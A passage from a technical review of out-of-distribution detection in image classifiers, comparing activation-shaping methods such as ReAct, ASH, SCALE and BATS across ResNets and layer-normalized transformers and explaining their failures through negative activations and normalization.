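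| SwinV2-B | 87.99% | 81.75% | 84.87% | 51.24% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.30% | 80.33% | 80.10% | 64.32% |
| DeiT3-B | 86.76% | 83.01% | 74.73% | 80.49% |
| BEiTv2-B | 88.67% | 83.81% | 84.94% | 66.84% |

The Mahalanobis distance is the worst of the four on ResNet-50 and the best on every layer-normalized network. Unlike SCALE, it requires training data to estimate the class averages and their spread. But it uses the same penultimate vector, so on these networks that vector still contains the information needed to recognize OOD images, and the shaping methods fail to use it.

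### Two definitions of FPR95 give different answers

On ViT-B/16, ReAct either leaves FPR95 unchanged or improves it by 22 points, depending on which group counts as positive. Kim and colleagues count ID images as positive, while the figures of Guglielmo and Masana follow OpenOOD's convention, with OOD images as positive:

| ViT-B/16 | AUROC, Kim | AUROC, Guglielmo | FPR95, ID positive (Kim) | FPR95, OOD positive (Guglielmo) |
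|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.62% | 81.03% | 65.99% | 63.75% |
| Largest logit | 77.08% | 77.45% | 65.60% | 84.44% |
| Energy | 72.05% | 72.35% | 70.83% | 88.48% |
| ReAct | 78.71% | 79.12% | 70.81% | 66.15% |
| SCALE | 68.31% | 68.64% | 72.90% | 89.52% |

The AUROCs are nearly identical, so the two papers almost certainly evaluated the same detectors. Their FPR95 values differ because the papers compute FPR95 at opposite ends of the score distributions.

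When OOD images are the positive class, the highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. The energy score then rejects 88.48% of ImageNet images, so a small share of OOD images score higher than most ID images. ReAct reduces this to 66.15%, as we would expect from a method that limits extreme activations.

When ID images are the positive class, the lowest-scoring ones determine the threshold. On ViT-B/16, ReAct leaves these images mixed with ordinary OOD images, and the detector still accepts about 71% of the OOD images.

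DICE shows the same split on this network. Zhao and colleagues, who count ID images as positive, found that it raised FPR95 from 73.96% to 89.68%. With OOD images as positive, it lowered FPR95 from 88.48% to 65.23%. The test sets also differ, so the definition may not explain the whole disagreement, but AUROC rose by a similar amount in both cases. SCALE shows the split on ConvNeXt-B too, raising FPR95 from 87.01% to 92.10% with ID images as positive and lowering it from 93.29% to 76.53% with OOD images as positive.

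The choice of FPR95 definition matters less for ReAct on ResNet-50, where ReAct improves FPR95 by 14 points under one definition and 8 under the other. If FPR95 is the only metric reported, whether a method appears to help or hurt a transformer may depend entirely on the definition used.

### Milder failures on CIFAR

The failures are less extreme on the small-image CIFAR datasets. Zhao and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 that they fine-tuned on CIFAR and a very small MLP-Mixer that they trained on CIFAR from scratch. The averages cover eight OOD sets, including the other CIFAR dataset:

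| AUROC | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | Mixer, CIFAR-10 | Mixer, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.61% | 85.24% | 82.86% | 73.07% |
| Energy | 97.22% | 88.82% | 82.84% | 75.30% |
| ReAct | 97.29% | 88.84% | 81.85% | 75.87% |
| DICE | 92.41% | 42.05% | 52.17% | 44.48% |
| ASH-P | 95.31% | 87.66% | 66.93% | 65.27% |
| ASH-B | 69.54% | 56.39% | 53.00% | 57.20% |
| ASH-S | 91.06% | 84.25% | 68.02% | 59.63% |

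Every version of ASH does worse than the energy score here, though none reverses the ranking. On the ViT, ASH-S loses 6.2 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. The loss is more visible in FPR95, which rises from 12.40% to 39.93% on CIFAR-10. ReAct makes almost no difference. DICE loses 47 points on CIFAR-100, although it helped the same architecture on ImageNet.

The number of classes and the OOD images may explain why ASH's results were milder on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, but the experiments do not separate the two. Gentler settings do not explain the difference, because ASH pruned more heavily on CIFAR-10. ASH-S pruned at the 95th percentile there and the 90th on ImageNet, and ASH-P pruned at the 90th instead of the 60th. Pre-training does not fully explain it either, because the Mixer had none and also avoided a reversal.

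On the fine-tuned ViT, the energy score beats MSP by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it trails MSP by about 9 points with the same architecture. Layer normalization alone therefore does not make the energy score weak, and a transformer does not always reverse ASH's ranking.

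## Why do ASH and SCALE fail when activations can be negative?

Negative activations cause two problems. First, positive and negative values cancel in the scaling ratio $r$, so $r$ no longer measures how concentrated an image's activations are. Second, pruning deletes every strongly negative activation, although the classifier uses those values as evidence. SCALE has only the first problem and ASH-P only the second. ASH-S has both, and ASH-B has a further problem with the constant it assigns. A direct test supports the explanation for $r$, but the explanation for ASH's reversed rankings is still partly inference.

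### Where the negative values come from

Guglielmo and Masana took ten high-scoring models from a public ImageNet leaderboard and found that eight lack rectified penultimate activations. These are three ConvNeXts, two DeiTs (ViTs with a revised training recipe), two EfficientNets and CvT-13, a transformer with some convolutional layers. The other two, RegNet-Y-640 and ResNet-152, are convolutional networks that end in a ReLU. The list is a rough sample and may contain a copying error, since it gives a small DeiT the same accuracy as the largest ConvNeXt, 87.76%. Still, it suggests that the networks these methods were designed for are now a minority among strong classifiers.

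The same list gives each model's nonlinearity, which is GELU for six of the eight and SiLU for the EfficientNets. In the GELU models, the penultimate activations would take both signs even if every GELU were replaced with a ReLU, because other operations follow the last GELU and the final layer normalization centers the vector on zero. A ReLU after the final normalization would remove the negative values.

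Kim and colleagues also attribute the negative values on ViT and Swin to this centering. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026), a paper on a detector of the same name, lists the output of the final normalization layer as the penultimate vector of both networks, so the vector does not pass through a nonlinearity after normalization. The learned shift $\beta$ could lift every entry above zero, but Kim and colleagues' plots of the activations show that it does not. EfficientNet has no final layer normalization, and its negative values come from the nonlinearity.

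### Positive and negative values cancel

The ratio $r$ is the total activation divided by that of the strongest units. When activations are rectified, $r$ is at least 1 and rises as activation spreads over more units. Xu and colleagues assumed rectified activations because the network ends in a ReLU, so their proposition does not cover layer-normalized models.

Suppose an ID image has the activations (4, 3, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2, −2, −2) and an OOD image has (8, 2, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2, −2, −3). The positive activations are the same as in the earlier example, and the top two again count as strong. The ID image's total is 8 − 8 = 0, so its ratio is 0/7 = 0. The OOD image's total is 10 − 9 = 1, so its ratio is 1/10 = 0.10. The OOD image now has the higher ratio, even though its activation is still more concentrated.

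There are two simple ways to correct the ratio. One applies a ReLU before adding up the activations. The other uses absolute values throughout, including when it selects the strongest units:

$$r_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\sum_{i:\,|z_i| > P_p(|z|)} |z_i|} .$$

With absolute values, the OOD image's two strongest activations are 8 and −3, and its ratio is 19/11. The table also shows what SCALE would do to largest logits of 10 for the ID image and 9 for the OOD image, ignoring biases:

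| How the ratio treats negative values | $r$, ID | $r$, OOD | ID logit after scaling | OOD logit after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them with their sign | 0/7 = 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Sets them to zero (ReLU) | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 31.4 | 24.5 |
| Uses absolute values | 16/7 ≈ 2.29 | 19/11 ≈ 1.73 | 98.3 | 50.6 |

The signed ratio leaves almost no gap between the two images. Both corrections restore the right order, and the absolute ratio separates the images more.

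With unrectified activations, $r$ also no longer rises steadily with the percentile, as Guglielmo and Masana point out. In the OOD example, keeping all ten activations gives $r = 1$. Dropping only the −3 raises the denominator from 1 to 4 and lowers $r$ to 0.25. Dropping all the negative values lowers $r$ to 0.10, and keeping only the 8 raises it to 0.125. If the total is negative, $r$ is usually negative too, so $\exp(r)$ shrinks the activations.

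### What layer normalization does to the total

In a layer-normalized network, cancellation is built into the total. Write $u_i$ for the standardized values, which sum to zero, so that $z_i = \gamma_i u_i + \beta_i$. With $\bar\gamma$ for the average learned scale, the total is

$$Q = \sum_i \beta_i + \sum_i (\gamma_i - \bar\gamma)\,u_i .$$

If all the scales were equal, the second sum would vanish and $Q$ would be the same for every image. The ratio $r$ would then be this constant divided by the sum of the strongest activations. Images with stronger top activations would get a lower $r$ if the constant were positive and a higher $r$ if it were negative. A learned parameter that is the same for both images could therefore reverse their ranking by $r$.

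This explanation is deduced from the formula rather than measured, and it assumes that all scales are equal, which real ones are not. But it would explain why SCALE's effect varies so much among similar networks. On the four-dataset ImageNet suite, Djurisic and colleagues found that SCALE's AUROC was about 25 points below the energy score's on both ViT-L/16 and Swin-S, but 4 points above it on Swin-B.

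Kim and colleagues measured the ratio. On ResNet-50, ImageNet images have visibly higher ratios than OOD images. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, the two groups overlap, and OOD images sometimes have higher ratios.

### Correcting the ratio

If cancellation causes SCALE's losses, correcting the ratio should reverse them. Djurisic and colleagues introduced the ReLU correction in their work on logit scaling, after noticing that ResNet-50, DenseNet-101 and MobileNetV2 have non-negative activations while ViT, Swin and MLP-Mixer do not. The ReLU affects only the ratio, so the final layer still receives the negative values.

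Kim and colleagues proposed using absolute values instead. They plotted the activations of several networks with negative values and found that OOD images produce heavier tails than ID images, with more extreme values on both sides of zero. Strongly negative activations can therefore indicate an unfamiliar image, as strongly positive ones can, but a ReLU discards that information. When all activations are non-negative, as in ResNet-50, the ratio computed from absolute values equals the original, so the results do not change.

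They compared the original ratio with both corrections on the five OpenOOD v1.5 test sets:

| AUROC | Energy | Largest logit | MSP | SCALE | SCALE with ReLU ratio | SCALE with absolute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.05% | 77.08% | 80.62% | 68.31% | 78.73% | 81.59% |
| Swin-B | 64.20% | 72.15% | 79.33% | 63.58% | 76.06% | 77.51% |
| SwinV2-B | 72.82% | 78.12% | 81.75% | 51.24% | 76.72% | 81.05% |
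| ConvNeXt-B | 57.63% | 73.80% | 80.33% | 64.32% | 79.62% | 81.45% |
| DeiT3-B | 77.71% | 81.49% | 83.01% | 80.49% | 80.19% | 80.49% |
| BEiTv2-B | 78.72% | 81.51% | 83.81% | 66.84% | 75.38% | 81.17% |

The absolute ratio raises SCALE's AUROC by 13 to 30 points on five of the six networks, and SCALE then beats the energy score on all six. The ReLU ratio gives most of this gain on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, but on BEiTv2-B, SCALE with the ReLU ratio still falls below the energy score. On ViT-B/16, the absolute ratio helps on every test set, raising AUROC from 73.62% to 90.63% on iNaturalist and from 56.78% to 65.77% on SSB-hard. Average FPR95, with ID images as positive, falls from 72.90% to 61.10%.

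Some of this gain comes from enlarging the activations rather than from measuring concentration. The absolute ratio is always at least 1, so it multiplies the activations by at least 2.7. This brings the energy score closer to the largest logit, which is a better score on these networks. Comparing with the largest logit is therefore fairer, because it shows what the differences in the ratio add. They add 4.5 points on ViT-B/16, 5.4 on Swin-B, 2.9 on SwinV2-B and 7.7 on ConvNeXt-B, compared with 6.2 on ResNet-50. They subtract 0.3 points on BEiTv2-B and 1.0 on DeiT3-B.

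Kim and colleagues' plots are consistent with this. On BEiTv2-B, the ID and OOD distributions of the absolute ratio nearly coincide. On DeiT3-B, the two groups look less separated after the correction than before.

DeiT3-B shows most clearly that negative activations alone do not determine how badly $r$ fails. It has negative activations and a final layer normalization, yet the original SCALE already beats the energy score there, and using the absolute ratio leaves the average AUROC unchanged at 80.49%. AUROC rises on NINCO, SSB-hard and iNaturalist but falls on OpenImage-O and on Textures, where it drops from 85.77% to 82.25%. FPR95 improves from 65.09% to 62.53%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ratio is unreliable on this network because the density of its activations fluctuates at large absolute values instead of declining smoothly.

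The correction also doesn't give SCALE the 9-point lead over MSP that it has on ResNet-50. With the absolute ratio, SCALE beats MSP by about 1 point on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B and trails it on the other four networks. Cancellation explains why SCALE often does worse than no scaling, but not all of the difference between these networks and ResNet-50.

### Pruning deletes negative evidence

SCALE keeps every activation, so these results do not explain why ASH fails. Cancellation in $r$ cannot be the whole reason either, because ASH-P never computes $r$ and fails as badly as ASH-S.

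When a unit's activation and weight are both negative, its contribution to the logit is positive, so a strongly negative activation can be evidence for a class. Zhao and colleagues write the largest logit, apart from its bias, as a sum over ranges of activation values:

$$\ell_{\max} = \sum_{[a,b)} \; \sum_{i:\, a \le z_i < b} w_i z_i ,$$

where $w_i$ are the weights of the predicted class. Pruning removes every range below the threshold from this sum. On ResNet-50, those ranges contain only small values. On a ViT, they also contain the most negative ones, which may contribute as much as the most positive.

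In the example, suppose the ID image's class has a weight of 1 on the first three units and −1 on the last five. The positive and negative activations each contribute 8 to the image's logit, for a total of 16. After pruning, only 4 and 3 remain, and the logit falls to 7. Suppose the OOD image fits its predicted class less well, with weights of 1 on the first two units, −1 on the sixth, seventh and eighth, and 1 on the last two. Its logit is 10 + 4 − 5 = 9. Pruning removes both the 4 and the −5, so the logit rises to 10 and is now higher than the ID image's. ASH-S then multiplies the ID logit by $\exp(0)$ and the OOD logit by $\exp(0.10)$, which widens the gap to 7 against 11.1.

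Lighter pruning hardly helps. If a vector's entries follow a normal distribution centered on zero, pruning at the 65th percentile leaves 49% of its squared length. If a ReLU has already removed the negative entries, the same pruning leaves 99%. At the 90th percentile, the figures are 32% and 65%. Real activations do not follow these distributions exactly, but the comparison explains why the same setting can be mild on a ResNet and severe on a ViT. Tuning the percentile could not fix ASH-S either, because on a vector roughly symmetric around zero, every percentile in Kim and colleagues' search gives a positive threshold and would have removed all negative activations.

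### ASH-B can reverse the signs

ASH-B has an additional problem because the constant it assigns to the surviving activations, $s/n$, is positive only if the total before pruning, $s$, is positive. Djurisic and colleagues describe it as a "positive constant".

In the example, the ID image's activations sum to zero, so ASH-B sets the whole vector to zero and only the biases remain as logits. The OOD image becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0, …). If an image's activations summed to −3, ASH-B would set its two strongest units to −1.5, and the units that best support the predicted class would then lower that class's logit.

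This could explain why ASH-B's results vary so widely among layer-normalized models, including the wide gap between the two MLP-Mixers. The total $s$ depends partly on the sum of the learned shifts, so it could be positive for most images on one network and negative for most on another. Checking the sign of $s$ for a sample of images on each network would be enough to test this conjecture.

In their overview of methods, Guglielmo and Masana give a different formula for ASH-B, which sets the surviving activations to their own average. The constant would be 3.5 for the ID image and 5 for the OOD image, and it stays positive as long as that average is positive. Results for "ASH-B" on a transformer may therefore depend on which formula the code uses, though the choice cannot flip any signs on a ResNet.

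### Why AUROC falls far below 50%

Losing information would normally push AUROC toward 50%, so it cannot by itself explain a reversed ranking. No measurement so far directly shows how the reversal happens, but several are consistent with the following explanation.

Layer normalization removes most differences in the overall size of activations. *GEODE* (2026) describes a method that trains networks to give unfamiliar inputs a different vector length, and warns that ViTs are a poor fit because their final normalization makes this length nearly constant. Before the learned scale and shift, the vector's length is exactly $\sqrt{m}$, or about 27.7 for ViT-B/16's 768 activations. An ID image on such a network therefore can't get a high logit through generally stronger activations. Its activations must match a class's weights in sign as well as size.

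Kim and colleagues measured this match and found that a smaller share of an ID image's contributions oppose the predicted class than of an OOD image's. If that holds for the negative activations, pruning them lowers ID logits more than OOD logits, as in the example. Comparing the contributions that pruning removes from ID and OOD images would test this inference directly.

The heavier tails of OOD activations probably add to the effect. When two vectors have the same length, the one with heavier tails has more of its length in extreme entries, and pruning keeps the positive ones. For example, pruning at the 90th percentile keeps 32% of the squared length when the entries are normally distributed, and 39% when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails at the same variance. At the 65th percentile, however, the figures are 49% and 50%. Since ASH-S still ranks images backwards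 at the 65th percentile, heavy tails are unlikely to be the main cause.

This account also fits the finding that the reversal is strongest on iNaturalist, which is easy to detect with ordinary scores. If iNaturalist images match the classes least well, they have the least supporting evidence to lose.

Negative activations do not always produce a reversal. ASH-S is close to chance on DeiT3-B and well above it on the ViT that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR. On Swin-B, Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 53.4% for ASH, whereas Kim and colleagues report 23.63% for ASH-S. The two papers used different test sets and different trained copies of Swin-B. Even without shaping, the energy score has an AUROC of 84.0% on one copy and 64.20% on the other. How a network was trained must therefore affect how much of its ID evidence lies in the negative activations, or how well the remaining evidence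 ranks the images.

### Are layer-normalized features uniform?

Yang and colleagues instead argue that ASH fails because it needs sparse activations, whereas transformer features are "uniformly distributed due to LayerNorm". In their test, ASH's AUROC falls from 83.7% on ResNet-50 to 36.8% on ViT-B/16. The second figure clearly indicates a reversed ranking, although they call it near chance.

The claim is wrong if taken literally, because standardizing a vector shifts and rescales its values without changing the shape of their distribution. If 767 of 768 entries are zero and one is positive, layer normalization turns the positive entry into 27.7 and the others into −0.04, before the learned scale and shift, so the values are as concentrated as before. A uniform distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 would also have no values beyond ±1.73, but Kim and colleagues' plots show long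 tails. Yang and colleagues describe the ViT activations in one of their figures as symmetric, which does not mean uniform.

If every image's activations were uniformly distributed around zero, the absolute ratio in the corrected version of SCALE would be $1/(1-p^2)$ for all of them, or about 3.6 at the 85th percentile. The corrected version would then rank images almost exactly as the largest logit does. On four of the six layer-normalized networks, it outperforms the largest logit by 3 to 8 points, so the shape of the activation distribution must differ between ID and OOD images.

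A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. If "uniformly distributed" means that information is spread over most units instead of a few, pruning should do more damage than on a ResNet. That would explain why detection becomes less accurate, but not why the ranking is consistently backwards.

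## Is batch normalization the cause?

Negative activations explain much of why shaping methods fail on transformers. Batch normalization, an older explanation, cannot fully explain when these methods work. In the ReAct paper, Sun and colleagues suggested that batch normalization makes OOD images produce abnormally high activations. But ReAct, which caps activations, also improves detection on networks without batch normalization, and SCALE fails on EfficientNet, which uses it throughout.

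### How stored statistics could inflate an activation

Sun and colleagues point out that batch normalization applies each channel's stored mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ to OOD images too, although their values may have a different mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. After normalization, and ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$, the OOD values have

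$$\text{mean} = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = |\gamma|\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}} .$$

For training images, the same formulas give $\beta$ and $|\gamma|$, as the network expects.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation (SD) of 1, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. If its values are normally distributed and then pass through a ReLU, the averages are as follows:

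| Images | Values in the channel | Statistics used | After batch normalization | Average after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | mean 2, SD 1 | stored | mean 0, SD 1 | 0.40 |
| OOD | mean 4, SD 1 | stored | mean 2, SD 1 | 2.01 |
| OOD | mean 4, SD 3 | stored | mean 2, SD 3 | 2.45 |
| OOD | mean 4, SD 3 | their own | mean 0, SD 1 | 0.40 |
| OOD | mean 0, SD 1 | stored | mean −2, SD 1 | 0.01 |

A higher mean raises the average activation from 0.40 to 2.01, and a wider spread raises it further to 2.45. Standardizing the OOD images with their own statistics brings it back to 0.40.

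The last row shows that a mismatch can also lower an activation, but only slightly. Shifting the input up by 2 adds 1.61 to the average, while shifting it down by 2 removes only 0.39, because the ReLU's output cannot fall below zero. Even if OOD images raised as many channels as they lowered, the averages across units would therefore be positively skewed. This could explain the skew that Sun and colleagues observed and included in their theory but did not explain. But the skew in this example comes from the ReLU, and any shift in the values before it would have the same effect, whatever its cause. The example also leaves out ResNet-50's skip connection, which is added before the last ReLU.

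There is a more basic difficulty. At test time, batch normalization is a fixed operation that merges with the convolution before it. If the convolution computes $w \cdot x$, and $s = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\epsilon}$, then

$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x-\mu_{\text{in}}}{s}+\beta = \Bigl(\frac{\gamma}{s}\,w\Bigr)\cdot x + \Bigl(\beta-\frac{\gamma\,\mu_{\text{in}}}{s}\Bigr) .$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary convolution with different weights and a different bias. Engineers often merge the convolution and batch normalization to speed up a finished network, which then contains no normalization but gives the same outputs. Mismatched statistics are thus one case of a mismatch that occurs in every trained network when constants fitted to one kind of image are applied to another. Batch normalization, unlike layer and group normalization, leaves an unusually strong response in place, but so does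 a network with no normalization.

### The oracle experiment

To test their idea, Sun and colleagues re-estimated ResNet-50's batch-normalization statistics on a batch of OOD images and used the new values to score OOD images. They call this an oracle, because a real detector does not know in advance which images are OOD.

| AUROC, ResNet-50 | Energy | ReAct | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95% | 96.22% | 99.59% |
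| SUN | 85.89% | 94.20% | 99.09% |
| Places | 82.86% | 91.58% | 98.32% |
| Textures | 85.99% | 89.80% | 91.43% |

The original table appears to have its SUN and Places headings swapped, and the copy in Sun's dissertation has the same order. The energy and ReAct values under "Places" match the paper's main results for SUN, and those under "SUN" match the main results for Places. The rows above follow the main results, assuming that each column's oracle value is for the same dataset as its energy and ReAct values.

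The oracle detects OOD images almost perfectly on three of the four sets, and ReAct achieves 56% to 70% of the oracle's gain over the energy score. With the new statistics, the activations of OOD images also look normal, with a nearly constant mean and standard deviation across units. Sun and colleagues conclude that they have found a fundamental cause of overconfidence on OOD data.

The normal-looking activations are weak evidence because the formula nearly guarantees them. Standardizing a batch with its own mean and standard deviation gives every channel a mean of $\beta$ and a standard deviation of $|\gamma|$, whatever the images are, even if they are random noise.

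The AUROC values have a different problem. Every image in the batch is OOD, so the choice of statistics depends on whether an image is ID or OOD. In effect, ID images pass through one network and OOD images through another, and any difference between the two can separate the scores, whether or not the stored statistics caused the original errors.

Re-estimation also removes whatever the images in a batch have in common. In a batch containing only daisies, which are an ImageNet class, channels that respond to petals would have a high mean. Standardizing would subtract that mean, along with much of the evidence that the images show daisies. Their scores could fall sharply even though every image is in-distribution. If they did, low scores for a batch of plants would not show that re-estimation had corrected an error on unfamiliar images.

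Sun and colleagues do not report such a control. Another control would be to re-estimate the statistics on OOD images and use them for both groups, so that all images pass through the same network. Mixing ID and OOD images in each batch would also prevent the batch statistics from leaking which group an image belongs to.

Detectors that process one image at a time can outperform the oracle. Sun and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound for ReAct, but its AUROC on Textures is 91.43%. On the same dataset, Kim and colleagues report 96.73% for SCALE and 97.11% for ASH-S, using a ResNet-50 that keeps its stored statistics. Their energy baseline on Textures is within a point of the ReAct paper's, so the setup is unlikely to explain the difference.

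### ReAct with other kinds of normalization

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from the same paper. Sun and colleagues also applied ReAct to two ImageNet classifiers without batch normalization. One uses group normalization, which takes its mean and variance from each image. The other uses weight normalization, which writes each weight vector as a length times a direction,

$$w = g\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

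and trains $g$ and $v$ separately. Weight normalization standardizes no activations, so the network has no stored mean or variance that could fail to match.

| Average over four OOD sets | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization (ResNet-50) | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |
| Weight normalization | 50.34% | 26.80% | 87.62% | 93.76% |
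| Group normalization | 66.28% | 51.58% | 85.38% | 87.48% |

With weight normalization, ReAct reduces FPR95 by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 27 points on ResNet-50. Half of the reduction with weight normalization comes from Textures, where FPR95 falls from 61.65% to 13.74%, compared with a drop of only 6 points on ResNet-50. A cap can therefore help without stored activation statistics. Sun and colleagues also report that OOD images produce the familiar irregular activations on both networks, and they plot them for weight normalization. They explain this more broadly than in their original hypothesis, saying that all of these networks have adapted to ID data, so OOD data produces abnormal activations.

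The gain is smaller with group normalization, where FPR95 improves by 14.7 points and AUROC by 2.1 points. On Textures, FPR95 improves from 69.17% to 62.50%, but AUROC falls from 83.22% to 81.76%.

Group normalization computes its statistics separately for each input, which might explain why the cap does less here. If an OOD image produces strong activations across a whole group of channels, group normalization scales them down, leaving less for the cap to remove. A peak in a single channel remains, because it still stands out from the rest of its group. With batch or weight normalization, both kinds of excess reach the final layer. This would fit the order of the gains in the table, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern, and they may differ in other ways.

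Neither the ReAct paper nor Sun's dissertation names the two architectures or states whether they end in a ReLU. Group normalization is common in ResNets, which end in a ReLU, but these networks may not have been ResNets. The experiment therefore shows that ReAct can work without batch normalization, but not that it can work when rectified activations are also absent.

### BATS uses batch normalization to set the limits

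Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, treat batch normalization as a source of information. Its learned parameters already describe where ID values usually lie, since training images leave the operation with a mean of $\beta_c$ and a standard deviation of $|\gamma_c|$ in channel $c$. Their method, BATS, limits each channel's output to the range

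$$\beta_c - \lambda|\gamma_c| \quad\text{to}\quad \beta_c + \lambda|\gamma_c|$$

and then passes it to the nonlinearity as usual. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the width of the range. BATS reads everything else from the stored parameters, so it needs no images to compute its limits.

Unlike ReAct, BATS gives each channel its own limits. In a channel with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, an output of 0.9 is four standard deviations above the mean. ReAct leaves this output unchanged because its cap on ResNet-50 is 1.00, while BATS with $\lambda = 1.25$ lowers it to 0.35.

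Zhu and colleagues report these averages on the four-dataset ImageNet suite:

| | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | FPR95, BATS | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct | AUROC, BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.16% | 32.22% | 27.11% | 85.82% | 92.95% | 94.28% |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.85% | 35.45% | 29.54% | 87.10% | 91.88% | 93.20% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.00% | 46.70% | 41.09% | 85.46% | 88.05% | 90.39% |

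The BATS experiments replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation of it, so their baseline results differ slightly from those in the ReAct paper. On ResNet-50, most of BATS's lead over ReAct comes from Textures, where FPR95 is 51.31% for ReAct and 38.90% for BATS. The two perform about equally on Places. ASH-B and SCALE have since achieved a lower average FPR95 on ResNet-50.

BATS also improves other scores. On ResNet-50, it reduces the average FPR95 of MSP from 63.18% to 52.79%. For GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, it reduces FPR95 from 40.08% to 21.53%.

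The "typical range" can exclude most ID values. Zhu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1.25$ for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 but 0.4 for MobileNetV2. If ID values are normally distributed, as they assume, clipping at 1.25 standard deviations from the mean changes 21% of the values and leaves 66% of their variance. Clipping at 0.4 changes 69% and leaves only 13% of the variance. The benefit on MobileNetV2 therefore can't come only from removing rare values.

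Their theory is closer to ReAct's than it looks. They calculate how far the upper limit lowers an average rectified ID activation, and the result is

$$|\gamma|\,\bigl[\phi(\lambda) - \lambda\,(1-\Phi(\lambda))\bigr] .$$

This is the ReAct paper's formula for the average reduction when the cap is $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean. The reduction is 0.05 standard deviations for $\lambda = 1.25$ and 0.23 for $\lambda = 0.4$. Sun and colleagues argue that the reduction is useful because it is larger for OOD images. Zhu and colleagues treat the reduction for ID images as a drawback to weigh against the benefit of lower variance.

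### Clipping a vision transformer

Zhu and colleagues name the need for batch normalization as the main limitation of BATS, and Kim and colleagues left BATS out of their comparison for this reason. But the need is practical, because each unit's mean and standard deviation can be estimated from training images instead. Zhu and colleagues did this in an appendix, using 1,500 images, and clipped the penultimate activations to within one standard deviation of the mean. This variant, TFEM, works on any network.

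| FPR95, energy score | ViT-B/16, unclipped | ViT-B/16, TFEM | ResNet-50, unclipped | ResNet-50, TFEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 5.26% | 1.48% | 46.65% | 20.29% |
| SUN | 40.81% | 29.19% | 61.96% | 53.98% |
| Places | 48.75% | 40.12% | 67.97% | 43.37% |
| Textures | 34.06% | 30.44% | 56.06% | 38.24% |
| Average | 32.22% | 25.31% | 58.16% | 38.97% |

On the ViT, clipping improves detection on all four sets and raises average AUROC from 92.28% to 94.23%. This network has neither batch normalization nor rectified activations, so clipping can help without either.

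The energy score is already strong on this ViT, beating MSP by 4.6 points of AUROC, so the result is not just a correction of a weak energy score, as many of ReAct's gains on other transformers may be. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues used a version pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This may also explain the very low FPR95 on iNaturalist, since ImageNet-21K includes many plants.

Unlike ReAct, TFEM limits strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Zhu and colleagues did not run ReAct on the ViT, so their results do not show how much the lower limit contributes.

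On ResNet-50, TFEM does worse than BATS, with an FPR95 of 38.97% compared with 27.11%. Batch normalization may therefore supply better clipping limits than 1,500 images do. However, BATS clips before the nonlinearity and TFEM clips the finished activations, which could also contribute to the gap.

### Stored statistics do not always inflate activations

Zhu and colleagues also dispute the pattern that the hypothesis is meant to explain. They plotted the activations of WideResNet-28-10, a batch-normalized wide residual network from their CIFAR experiments, and found that activations did not always vary more across units for OOD images than for ID images. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the activations were lower and less variable than for the other datasets.

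Clipping also failed on Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, FPR95 was 17.58% for the energy score, 18.85% for ReAct and 25.17% for BATS. On SVHN, BATS reduced FPR95 from 56.05% to 50.60%. Clipping seems to help when OOD images produce excessive activations, and a network with stored batch-normalization statistics does not produce them for every OOD set.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to clipping too hard. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, BATS with $\lambda = 3$ raised FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet from 15.18% to 17.75%, while $\lambda = 8$ gave 15.10%. A limit eight standard deviations from the mean would almost never affect a normally distributed value, so this setting mostly recovers the baseline.

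### EfficientNet has batch normalization but not rectification

Comparing EfficientNet with MobileNetV2 can separate the effects of normalization from those of rectification. Their final layers match, except that EfficientNet uses SiLU instead of ReLU6, so its activations can fall to about −0.28. Both EfficientNet-B1 and MobileNetV2 have 1,280 penultimate activations.

Kim and colleagues tested both networks on the five OpenOOD v1.5 sets, counting ID images as positive for FPR95:

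| | EfficientNet-B1, AUROC | EfficientNet-B1, FPR95 | MobileNetV2, AUROC | MobileNetV2, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.47% | 68.31% | 79.00% | 74.55% |
| Largest logit | 74.38% | 72.76% | 81.61% | 69.15% |
| Energy | 66.60% | 87.28% | 81.33% | 68.80% |
| ReAct | 77.71% | 85.36% | 83.36% | 61.45% |
| ASH-S | 47.94% | 98.59% | 85.47% | 50.74% |
| SCALE | 50.79% | 97.87% | 86.66% | 47.43% |
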